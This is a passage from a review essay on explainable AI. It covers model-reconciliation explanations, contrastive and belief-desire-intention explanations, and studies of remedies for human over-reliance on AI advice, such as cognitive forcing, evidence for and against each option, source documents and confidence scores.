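The best figures in the National Academies review come from a 2016 study by Mercado and colleagues, which measured how often people correctly used an agent's recommendations and how often they correctly rejected them. Adding the agent's reasoning to a display of its current state raised correct use by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding projections and uncertainty raised correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%. These results are better evidence than a rise in trust, because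 a display that only made people more willing to agree would have lowered correct rejections.

The committee also cites a review by Wickens and colleagues of 15 studies, which found that transparency helps people who have been watching automation and have to step in. Some studies found that information about uncertainty increased trust, and others did not. Most found no increase in workload, but at least one did. The kinds of information displayed also varied widely between studies, so the committee could not tell which were most valuable.

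Researchers disagree about whether people can use such displays when they most need them. Some argue that people need current information during the task because agents that learn will change too fast for training to keep up. Others reply that people in demanding military work have no attention to spare and should learn about the agent in training beforehand or in a debriefing afterwards.

*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), a study of robots that share control with a person, says it remains unclear whether showing more of a robot's beliefs improves alignment and trust when the robot's behavior stays the same. One earlier system showed its beliefs but also changed how it learned from the user, so any benefit could have come from either change. The 2026 study therefore keeps the controller fixed and varies only how much information people get and whether they see or hear it.

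The right amount of transparency and explanation may depend on how closely the person and the agent work together. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) found in simulations that the effects of both varied with how much the person and the agent depended on each other. In morally sensitive situations, people also took on more responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences of a decision. Such explanations are about what might happen to people, so this benefit is separate from having an accurate account of the agent.

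A display or message also has no effect on someone who doesn't notice it. Almost nobody watching Wortham's robot, for example, connected the highlighted word "Sleep" with its stopping. In *First the action has to be perceived for communication to take place*, Sabu, Renoux and colleagues consider a robot that tells a co-worker in a noisy workshop that a part is defective. If he doesn't hear but the robot concludes that he did, it may wait forever for him to replace the part. If he hears but the robot concludes that he didn't, it repeats itself and annoys him. A robot that estimates the user's beliefs therefore also needs to estimate whether the user perceived each message.

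### Explanation as model reconciliation

A model reconciliation explanation tells the user where their model of the agent or its situation differs from the agent's own. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) introduced the approach, objecting that planning software usually justified a plan in terms of its own model. They called this a "soliloquy". Such a justification helps an engineer who knows that model, but a user with a different model may still think another plan is better.

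In the formal version, M_R is the robot's model, which contains its starting situation, its goal, and the requirements, effects and costs of its actions. The user's version of this model is m_R. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π according to model M, and it is infinite if the plan can't work in that model. C_min(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. A plan needs explaining when two conditions hold:

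- C(π, M_R) = C_min(M_R), so the plan is the best one in the robot's model.
- C(π, m_R) > C_min(m_R), so the user thinks there is a better one.

An explanation is a set of corrections, E. Each correction changes one item in the user's model to match the robot's. The explanation is complete if, once the user has accepted it, no other plan looks better:

C(π, m_R + E) = C_min(m_R + E)

A minimally complete explanation is the shortest set of corrections that the user needs in order to accept the plan. It can leave other differences between the user's model and the agent's uncorrected, whereas Hellström and Bensch's account of mismatch treats any difference as something to reduce.

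Suppose the delivery robot has to take a parcel to desk 12 by one of three routes. A fallen shelf blocks the main corridor, so the robot goes through the kitchen. A receptionist is puzzled because she doesn't know about the shelf. She also thinks the door to the courtyard, the third route, is locked, but it is open. Even her estimate of 6 minutes for the robot to cross the courtyard is wrong, because gravel would slow it down and it would take 9 (both figures are invented).

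| Route | Robot's model | Receptionist's model | After "a shelf blocks the corridor" | If she then finds the courtyard door open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | Blocked | 5 minutes | Blocked | Blocked |
| Kitchen | 8 minutes | 8 minutes | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Courtyard | 9 minutes | Locked | Locked | 6 minutes |

Before the explanation, the kitchen route scores 8 and the receptionist's best route, the corridor, scores 5, where lower is better. Telling her that a shelf blocks the corridor leaves the kitchen as the only route she thinks is possible. No smaller explanation would work, because without this one correction the corridor would still look better to her.

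To find such an explanation, the software starts from the user's model and tries corrections until the plan becomes the best one. Three differences between the models give only 2³ = 8 possible sets of corrections, but 20 differences give more than a million, and the software may have to work out the best plan again for each set. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also propose a faster approximate method, which does not guarantee that the plan is the best one.

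### What the smallest explanation leaves out

The receptionist now accepts the robot's route, but she still falsely believes that the courtyard route is shorter and that its door is locked. She accepts the robot's route only because she thinks the courtyard is closed. If someone tells her the door is open, she will have one fewer false belief, but she will again think the robot's route is a mistake.

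Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a real robot, the Fetch, which has wheels and one arm. It must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks its arm before carrying a block across the room. The minimally complete explanation is that it has to tuck its arm before moving. If the user later learns that it must also lower its torso, the plan will seem to be missing a step, because the user doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

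A minimally monotonic explanation avoids this problem. It is the shortest explanation that will still hold whatever else the user later learns about the robot's model. For the Fetch, it contains two corrections, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. For the receptionist, the two corrections would be that a shelf blocks the corridor and that the courtyard takes 9 minutes. She could then learn about the door without changing her mind about the kitchen.

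Even this explanation leaves her believing that the door is locked. If something blocks the kitchen tomorrow, she will expect the robot to be stuck when it is crossing the courtyard. Both explanations are meant to justify one plan, not to help her predict what the robot will do in another situation. Telling her every difference between the models would help her predict better, but in a real building the list could be very long.

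People seem to make a similar trade-off. In 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues asked 22 students to explain a robot's route to a teammate with a faulty map. Students with no limit on length mostly corrected every difference, while those asked to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

In a second experiment, 27 people judged whether the robot's routes were the best available, and could ask for corrections to their maps when unsure. After receiving an explanation, most judged correctly. Most also said they trusted the robot more by the end. But the researchers did not assign a control group to go without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations helped. Every route was also one the robot could follow.

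Model reconciliation takes the robot's model as the correct one. If the robot has mistaken a shadow for a fallen shelf, the same procedure will produce a clear, short explanation that persuades the receptionist to accept a needless detour. The explanation would be faithful, since the robot did choose the kitchen because it had recorded a shelf. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that several explanations can be equally short and that users don't value them equally.

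The basic method also assumes that the robot already knows the user's model. Chakraborti and colleagues called this a simplification in 2017. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes later work on finding one explanation that would satisfy any of several possible users. A robot could use this with visitors, only some of whom know about the shelf.

### Letting the user correct the robot

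*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems in a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. The robot doesn't need a full model of the user in advance, because it infers from a question what the user must have assumed. The user can also reply that the robot is wrong.

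The method starts when someone asks why the robot can't do something. Besch and colleagues distinguish assumptions about objects from assumptions about actions, and general knowledge from knowledge of the current scene. Combining these distinctions gives four ways the two models can diverge. A fifth case, which they call a false divergence, covers questions that imply a disagreement when there is none.

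| What the user assumes | Example | The robot's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The robot knows this kind of object | Grasping a toy pineapple | It doesn't know this object |
| The robot has located this object | Grasping a purple mug | It hasn't found a purple mug in the scene |
| The robot can do this kind of action | Cutting an apple | Nobody has trained it to cut |
| The robot can do this action now | Pouring into a green mug | It has to be holding the thermos first |
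| The robot can't do something (false divergence) | Grasping an apple | It can |

A language model checks the question against the robot's records in a fixed order: first whether the object is in the database of known objects, then whether the action is already available, whether the robot has located the object, and whether an unmet condition blocks the action. It reports the first result that explains the problem. If the action is neither available nor blocked, the software treats it as something nobody has trained the robot to do.

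The user can accept or dispute the robot's explanation. If the robot says it can't use the microwave because the door is closed, the user can answer, "But the microwave is open!", and the software corrects the robot's record. If the robot has missed an object, a vision model searches the camera image for it and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the user steers the arm towards the object, and the software adds the object to the robot's model of the scene. Users can't fix gaps in the robot's general knowledge this way, because teaching it a new skill usually takes an expert.

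This lets the user stop a persuasive explanation of the robot's mistake. But it also gives the user the final say, so a user who misremembers whether the microwave is open could introduce an error into the robot's record. The description of the method includes no independent check of the door before the record changes.

In a pilot on the real robot, with the researchers asking the questions, every answer was correct. They then ran 40 test cases three times each on a simulated copy of the robot:

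| Task | Test cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining that the robot has or hasn't located an object | 13 | 100% |
| Explaining which condition blocks an action | 11 | 78.8% |
| Suggesting how to find a missing object | 16 | 78.1% |

An image-reading model given the camera picture but not the robot's records did considerably worse on all three tasks, so the records provided information that common sense did not.

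Many of the errors about blocked actions came from unusual names in the robot's database. A kitchen cabinet, for example, was listed under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. When the researchers supplied a list of definitions for such names, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 92.4%. They had found the problem by examining failures on the same 11 cases, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. The accuracy figures average ratings by one of the researchers and by the language model that wrote the explanations. The two sets of ratings agreed closely, but ratings from someone outside the project would have been more convincing.

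Besch and colleagues found that the robot can usually identify the relevant difference between its records and a user's question. They have not yet run a user study, so it is still unknown whether the robot's answers give users a better account of it.

### When users want an explanation

Users would tire of an explanation for every action, so researchers have also studied when people want one. Much of this work uses belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs that store their beliefs about the world, their goals, and the plans they have committed to as separate items. Software can therefore retrieve the items behind an action and put them into words.

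In Wang, Calandra and Klös's *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), 33 people read about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things. In one scenario, the user asks the robot to load cups into the dishwasher, and it leaves the cups on the table and goes to the dishwasher first, because it can't open the closed door with its hands full. Each one-point rise in surprise, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds that someone wanted an explanation by 3.3 (95% interval 1.9 to 5.6).

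The reported figures imply that even people who were not at all surprised would want an explanation about 42% of the time, compared with 89% of the time for people in the middle of the surprise scale.

Participants also rated how useful six kinds of explanation were, from 1 to 5:

| What the explanation contained | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The key facts behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key facts and a redundant action | 4.06 |
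| A long list of the robot's beliefs | 3.88 |
| A long list of its intentions | 3.34 |
| Only the overall goal | 1.59 |
| Only the action | 1.53 |

The lowest score seems to conflict with Stange and Kopp's finding that stating an action made a robot's behaviour seem about as understandable as giving a reason did. Wang and colleagues' participants rated all six kinds of explanation for each scenario, which may have made the least detailed ones look worse. Neither study tested whether people understood the robot correctly.

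Wang and colleagues turned these results into a procedure. The robot keeps a list of the actions the user expects to come after each action. When its next action is not on the list, it gives an explanation and adds the action. The explanation contains the conditions that led to the current plan and the steps up to the next step that will change any of those conditions, such as opening the dishwasher door. The researchers implemented the procedure in a working program but have not tested it with users.

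The procedure can miss false accounts, because a user with a plausible but mistaken explanation may not be surprised. The woman at the office door expects a polite robot to wait for her, so its stopping would be on the list of actions she expects and would trigger no explanation. The robot also treats an action as expected after explaining it once, even if the user was out of the room or didn't hear.

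### Whether contrastive explanations help

People who ask why an agent did something often have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this instead of that?" and leaves out everything that applies to both options. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of an agent that fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out of the office. Someone who asks why the agent didn't borrow another person's card needs only two parts: it had its own card, and it prefers to use it.

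Winikoff compared full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans. Beyond about ten parts, full explanations could keep growing while the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length. He then showed people scenarios about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none, and analysed 104 responses.

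Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones for both machines, by half a point on a five-point scale. But people preferred the contrastive version in only two of the six scenarios. They preferred the full version in two others and had no significant preference in the rest. In one of the scenarios where they did not prefer the contrastive version, it explained why the robot had turned a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, though people may never have expected a toss. Because it covered only that choice, it left out what they probably wanted to know, that the pancake was ready to turn.

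Neither kind of explanation significantly increased trust compared with no explanation. In two scenarios, people who got a full explanation were less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who got none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. Contrastive explanations are also shorter than full ones, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the contrast from the benefit of brevity.

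Lower confidence can be useful. If the machine had made mistakes, a full explanation that made people more doubtful might have helped them catch some. Winikoff regarded both machines as trustworthy. He measured people's trust, preferences and sense of understanding, but did not test their accounts of the machines. His results are therefore good evidence that true explanations can be unwelcome, but they provide little evidence about whether explanations correct false beliefs.

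### Reviewing the task afterwards

Military teams and medical trainees often hold after-action reviews, in which they replay what happened and work out whether each error came from perception, decision-making or execution. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method for a person and an AI agent building a house together in Minecraft.

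Their tool plays back the person's view and the agent's view side by side and marks the agent's decisions on the timeline. The user can pause and ask questions of the language model GPT-4, which has a description of the mission and a log of each player's actions. For example, a user might notice that the agent kept chopping wood when they already had enough. The model could look up which phase of its program the agent was in, so the user would know what to expect in the next game.

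A review of this kind avoids overloading people during the task and lets them ask about whatever puzzled them. Because it comes after the task, it can't prevent an accident during it, so it suits work that the same team will repeat. Gu and colleagues have only proposed a test of it. People would play three games, with or without a review after each, while the researchers introduced faults into the agent's perception, decisions or actions to see whether the players could identify them. That would check people's accounts against known causes, which few of the studies of explanations have done.

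The answers also need checking. Gu and colleagues cite two earlier projects in which language models explained a robot's behaviour from its logs. One found significant accuracy problems, and the other found the explanations clear but not consistently correct. A user who can't read the log would have trouble telling a correct answer from an invented one.

### Agents whose state cannot be read out

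All the remedies that explain an agent's reasons depend on some record of those reasons. Gu and colleagues built their Minecraft tool for two kinds of agent, which leave different records. One follows a decision tree, and the log records which branch it took, so GPT-4 can look up the branch to explain why the agent chopped wood. The other uses a language model to choose its actions, and the researchers save its conversation with the user, so GPT-4 has to infer a reason from what the agent wrote and did.

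Besch and colleagues' method also depends on readable records. It works if the robot stores a cup under a name such as "mug_green", but not under "object_blob", and even "ikea_bagganas" caused errors. Model reconciliation requires even more, because the software must be able to list the conditions and costs of every action and recalculate the best plan after each correction.

Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that many modern systems develop internal representations that may not translate directly into human vocabulary. One response they describe is to have the machine learn to translate them into terms it shares with the user. But the translation could be wrong, and the user would then receive a neat correction that doesn't match the agent's internal state. Researchers would have to test the translation as they test a language model's explanations of itself.

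These remedies can correct only part of the user's account of a robot that combines a planner with a neural network. The delivery robot can tell the woman at the door that there may be a drop, and she can look down and see that there is none, but the planner's records won't show what caused the sensor's false reading.

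## Remedies that help users check an explanation

Several remedies give people a reason to doubt an AI's answer or a way to check it. These remedies aim to reduce over-reliance, but people who become more doubtful may also reject correct answers (under-reliance).

### Catching more errors without becoming more accurate

The attendant who supervised the delivery robot at 100 doorways accepted 72 of its 80 correct classifications and 12 of its 20 incorrect ones. Suppose the company now makes him look at each doorway on camera and record his own judgement before he sees the robot's. All figures in this example are invented.

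| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right classifications accepted (out of 80) | 72 | 68 |
| Wrong classifications overruled (out of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| Appropriate decisions (out of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Over-reliance rate | 60% | 40% |
| Under-reliance rate | 10% | 15% |

Over-reliance fell by 20 percentage points and under-reliance rose by only 5. But the robot is right four times as often as it is wrong, so the two changes cancel out. If e is the share of the system's answers that are wrong, then:

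change in appropriate decisions = e × fall in over-reliance − (1 − e) × rise in under-reliance

Here that is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 5 = 0.

The new rule may still be worthwhile. If sending the robot over a drop is ten times as bad as a needless detour, the total harm from the attendant's mistakes falls from 128 units (12 × 10 + 8) to 92 (8 × 10 + 12). If both mistakes are equally bad, the company gains nothing, and the job takes the attendant about 17 minutes longer, at ten seconds a doorway.

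### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A "cognitive forcing function" is a measure that makes people think before they accept an answer. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes several. In one, people answer a question themselves before they see the AI's answer, and can then change their own.

Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021, along with a 30-second wait for the AI's suggestion and a button that people had to press to see it. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation straight away chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people under the three measures. In those cases, the measures raised the share of correct choices from 8% to 27%, still well below the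 49% that people managed without any AI.

Overall accuracy was nearly the same with ordinary explanations (56%) and with forcing (57%). These averages imply that forcing made people about five points less accurate when the AI was right. The three forcing measures did about equally well, so the study gives no reason to prefer asking for a first judgement over imposing a short wait. People found the forcing versions more complex, and they performed best when the AI was wrong with the versions they liked and trusted least.

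Users who make their own judgement before seeing an AI's advice still often over-rely on it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer two law school admission questions and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone before seeing advice from the language model GPT-4o, which the researchers had arranged to be right on half of the law questions. The researchers then counted how often people followed advice that contradicted their first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the advice matches a person's first answer, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

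These are the results for the law questions:

| What people saw after answering | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% |
| Advice with a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| An argument that implied the answer without stating it | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced the use of wrong advice. They also seem to have reduced the use of right advice, though not significantly. The reminder had the best balance, but it brought no clear benefit on the bean task, and people may learn to ignore a warning that never changes. None of the three remedies significantly improved accuracy on either task.

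The implied answer also took more effort to use, because people on the bean task had to finish the AI's calculation themselves. Relative to their first attempt, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who got the number. Many didn't bother to finish the calculation, and the group moved towards helpful advice 67% of the time, compared with 91% for people who saw the number. This fits the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues.

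Experts may lose more than beginners by answering before they see an AI's advice. Le and colleagues cite studies of radiologists who, after making their own assessment, were less likely to use an AI's advice even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

People can also judge an AI's plan for a task. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied 214 people using an AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some about how the result would change if a key step were different, and some about both. For instance, a question about assumptions might lead someone to notice that a plan for summarising product reviews gives old and new reviews equal weight.

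Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. But participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so a company that relied on user feedback to choose between them would probably pick the less effective kind. Asking both kinds did not add to the benefit.

### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that decision aids should usually stop recommending an answer. In his alternative, "evaluative AI", the user chooses which possibilities to examine and the system gives evidence for and against each. In his example of diagnosing a skin lesion, the software narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor chooses to examine one of them, basal cell carcinoma. The software then lists the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that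 diagnosis, and its asymmetry and itchiness as evidence against. The doctor can examine the other two in the same way before deciding. The two-sided explanations of exam answers were similar, but they started from the AI's answer.

Le and colleagues built a version for house prices. It calculates how strongly each feature of a house supports a price category:

weight of evidence = log (share of houses in this category with the feature ÷ share of other houses with it)

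If 60% of expensive houses have a fireplace and 20% of other houses do, a fireplace has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of "expensive". If the shares were reversed, the weight would be −1.1, which is evidence against "expensive".

Their 302 participants each judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price:

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
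|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction and the evidence about it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence, without saying which price it concerned | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence about all three prices, with no prediction | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Hiding the model's prediction was enough to make people agree less often with its errors, but they also rejected far more of its correct predictions. Showing them evidence about every price avoided most of these extra rejections. With this evidence, people took no longer than with the ordinary recommendation, about 18 minutes for the whole task, and their estimates were slightly better.

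The researchers had picked houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, an unusually high error rate. By the formula above, evidence about all three prices increased appropriate decisions by about 7 percentage points (0.5 × 20.6 − 0.5 × 6.6). With a model that was wrong 10% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have reduced appropriate decisions by about 4 points. The gains and losses would be equal at an error rate of about 24%. The calculation shows how much the result depends on the choice of houses, although people might behave differently with a more accurate model, and someone who rejects a wrong price may still choose another wrong one.

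Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, happened to use a model close to that break-even point, since it was wrong about 5 of the 20 people in his sample. He asked 375 participants to estimate how likely it was that each of four people earned more than the median income. Lower scores were better, with 0 for perfect estimates and 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Participants who could open evidence for and against averaged 0.230, compared with 0.173 for those who saw only a recommendation and 0.200 for those with no help. The differences were not significant, so the study shows no benefit from the evidence but doesn't establish that it did harm. The study also did not measure over-reliance separately.

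In Kornowicz's study, people using evaluative AI took about 52 seconds per case, compared with 41 seconds for those with only a recommendation. Only 63% opened all the evidence, which supports Miller's own worry that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

The evidence can also be wrong. For one house in Le and colleagues' study, everything supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. All the participants chose medium, but the price was high. Checking the evidence more carefully would not have helped, because it came from the model that had made the mistake.

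### Showing the source documents

People are more likely to catch such a mistake when they have evidence from outside the model. Links to sources helped in Kim and colleagues' study, although most people never clicked one. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an earlier finding that people answering medical questions checked facts less when they had access to an AI.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made checking easier by putting the documents on the same screen as the AI's verdict. Their 208 participants saw eight claims, including one that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without producing the energy used to build it. The AI judged this false. Anyone who opened the documents could read that the claim came from a misleadingly cut quotation, which originally said that a windmill on a good site could repay the energy within three years. Participants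 then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim. Some participants also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty, but neither kind significantly changed how often they used wrong verdicts.

These results are encouraging, but every group had the documents, so the study can't show how much the documents helped. The safer choice was easy because people who chose "do more research" didn't have to do any. In a newsroom, someone would have to spend more time on each of the 27% of correct verdicts that people declined to use.

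Explanations may have replaced some checking. Of the people who got no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. People who trusted the AI more also used the documents less, so those most at risk of accepting an error may be the least likely to look for it. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

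### Explanations that cite the question

Users sometimes already have what they need to check an explanation. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in 24 matches. In one part of each match, a team agreed on an answer and then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The team could keep its answer, adopt one of the AI answers or give a new one.

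The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82% of the time. A randomly chosen AI teammate would have been right 59% of the time. When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. A player can check such an explanation by seeing whether the clue is in the question and fits the answer. In one case, an AI agreed with a team's answer with 95% confidence. A second AI gave a different answer with 80% confidence, but cited the question's wording. The team switched to the second AI's answer, which was right.

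The 12% figure may overstate the effect of citing clues. Nobody assigned explanations at random, and the 16 AI systems ranged in accuracy from about 30% to 80%. If the better systems also cited more clues, teams may have switched because those systems had better answers.

Quotes in an explanation can also mislead users. They were one of the best predictors of whether teams chose an explanation, but not of whether its answer was right. Grounding in evidence from the question was a more useful sign, since it predicted both.

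These matches also show a drawback of answering first. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time. The agreement seemed to confirm what the players already thought.

### Saying how sure the system is

A confidence score is easy to read and could help even someone who knows nothing about the subject. But it has to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers scored 80% are right, and likewise for other scores. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing an AI's confidence made people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is as close as any result in this section comes to what a remedy should achieve.

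The quiz players did worse. When teams based a decision on confidence scores, they were right only 52% of the time. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87%. A score of 90% from one system may mean something different from 90% from another, so people can't just choose the answer with the higher score.

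People also follow certainty scores that don't help them. Warren and colleagues balanced their claims so that high certainty was as common for wrong verdicts as for right ones. Participants, who had no way of knowing that the score was uninformative, still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones.

Highlighting uncertain words, as Bo and colleagues did, can also mark harmless choices of wording and miss errors. The colours marked words to which the model had given a low probability. A model can split its probability between "therefore" and "so" when either would lead to the same conclusion, and it can give a high probability to a false number. People who saw the highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and on the law questions their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

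### When the user cannot check the answer

Most of these remedies require some knowledge or a document to check against:

| Remedy | What the user has to be able to do | What it can reveal about the system |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | Form a reasonable opinion alone | Nothing |
| Evidence for and against | Weigh the evidence and notice what is missing | What the model counts for or against each option, if the evidence comes from its own calculations |
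| Source documents | Read them and judge whether they support the answer | What information the system had |
| Explanation citing the question | Check the clue and whether it fits | A stated reason, which may be post-hoc |
| Confidence score | Only read it, if it is calibrated | How often answers like this one are right |

Someone who can't judge whether two medicines are safe together gains little from guessing first. Source documents would help more, because it is easier to read a leaflet's warning against the combination than to know about the danger already. If there is no document, a calibrated score is the most promising of the five remedies, though users have to trust that someone else has tested it.

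Users can also judge a system by its record. In another part of the quiz matches, AI teammates could answer before the humans had seen their answers, and a team could control them only by muting them. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them active. But the teams muted too late 73% of the time, after the AI might already have lost them points. The teams also learned immediately whether each answer was right, whereas a patient who asks about medicines may never find out. Two-sided explanations may also help, as they seemed to with the exam problems.

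A check can also succeed while the user still misunderstands the system. Someone who opens every source and catches every error may still believe that the chatbot copies its answers from a database. First judgements and confidence scores do not correct that belief, but the remedies that correct a user's model of an agent are meant to.

Evaluative AI can do both in simple cases. Le and colleagues' evidence came from the same probabilities that their model used to predict prices, so it faithfully explained how the model weighed each feature. When a language model lists points for and against an answer, the list is not guaranteed to be faithful in this way. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants said that the explanations helped them spot errors in the AI's logic. Because those explanations were post-hoc, any real errors the participants found were in the explanations and not necessarily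 in the AI's logic.

A false account of the system may do little harm to someone who checks every answer. But few people have time for that, and the rest will use their account of the system to decide which answers to check.
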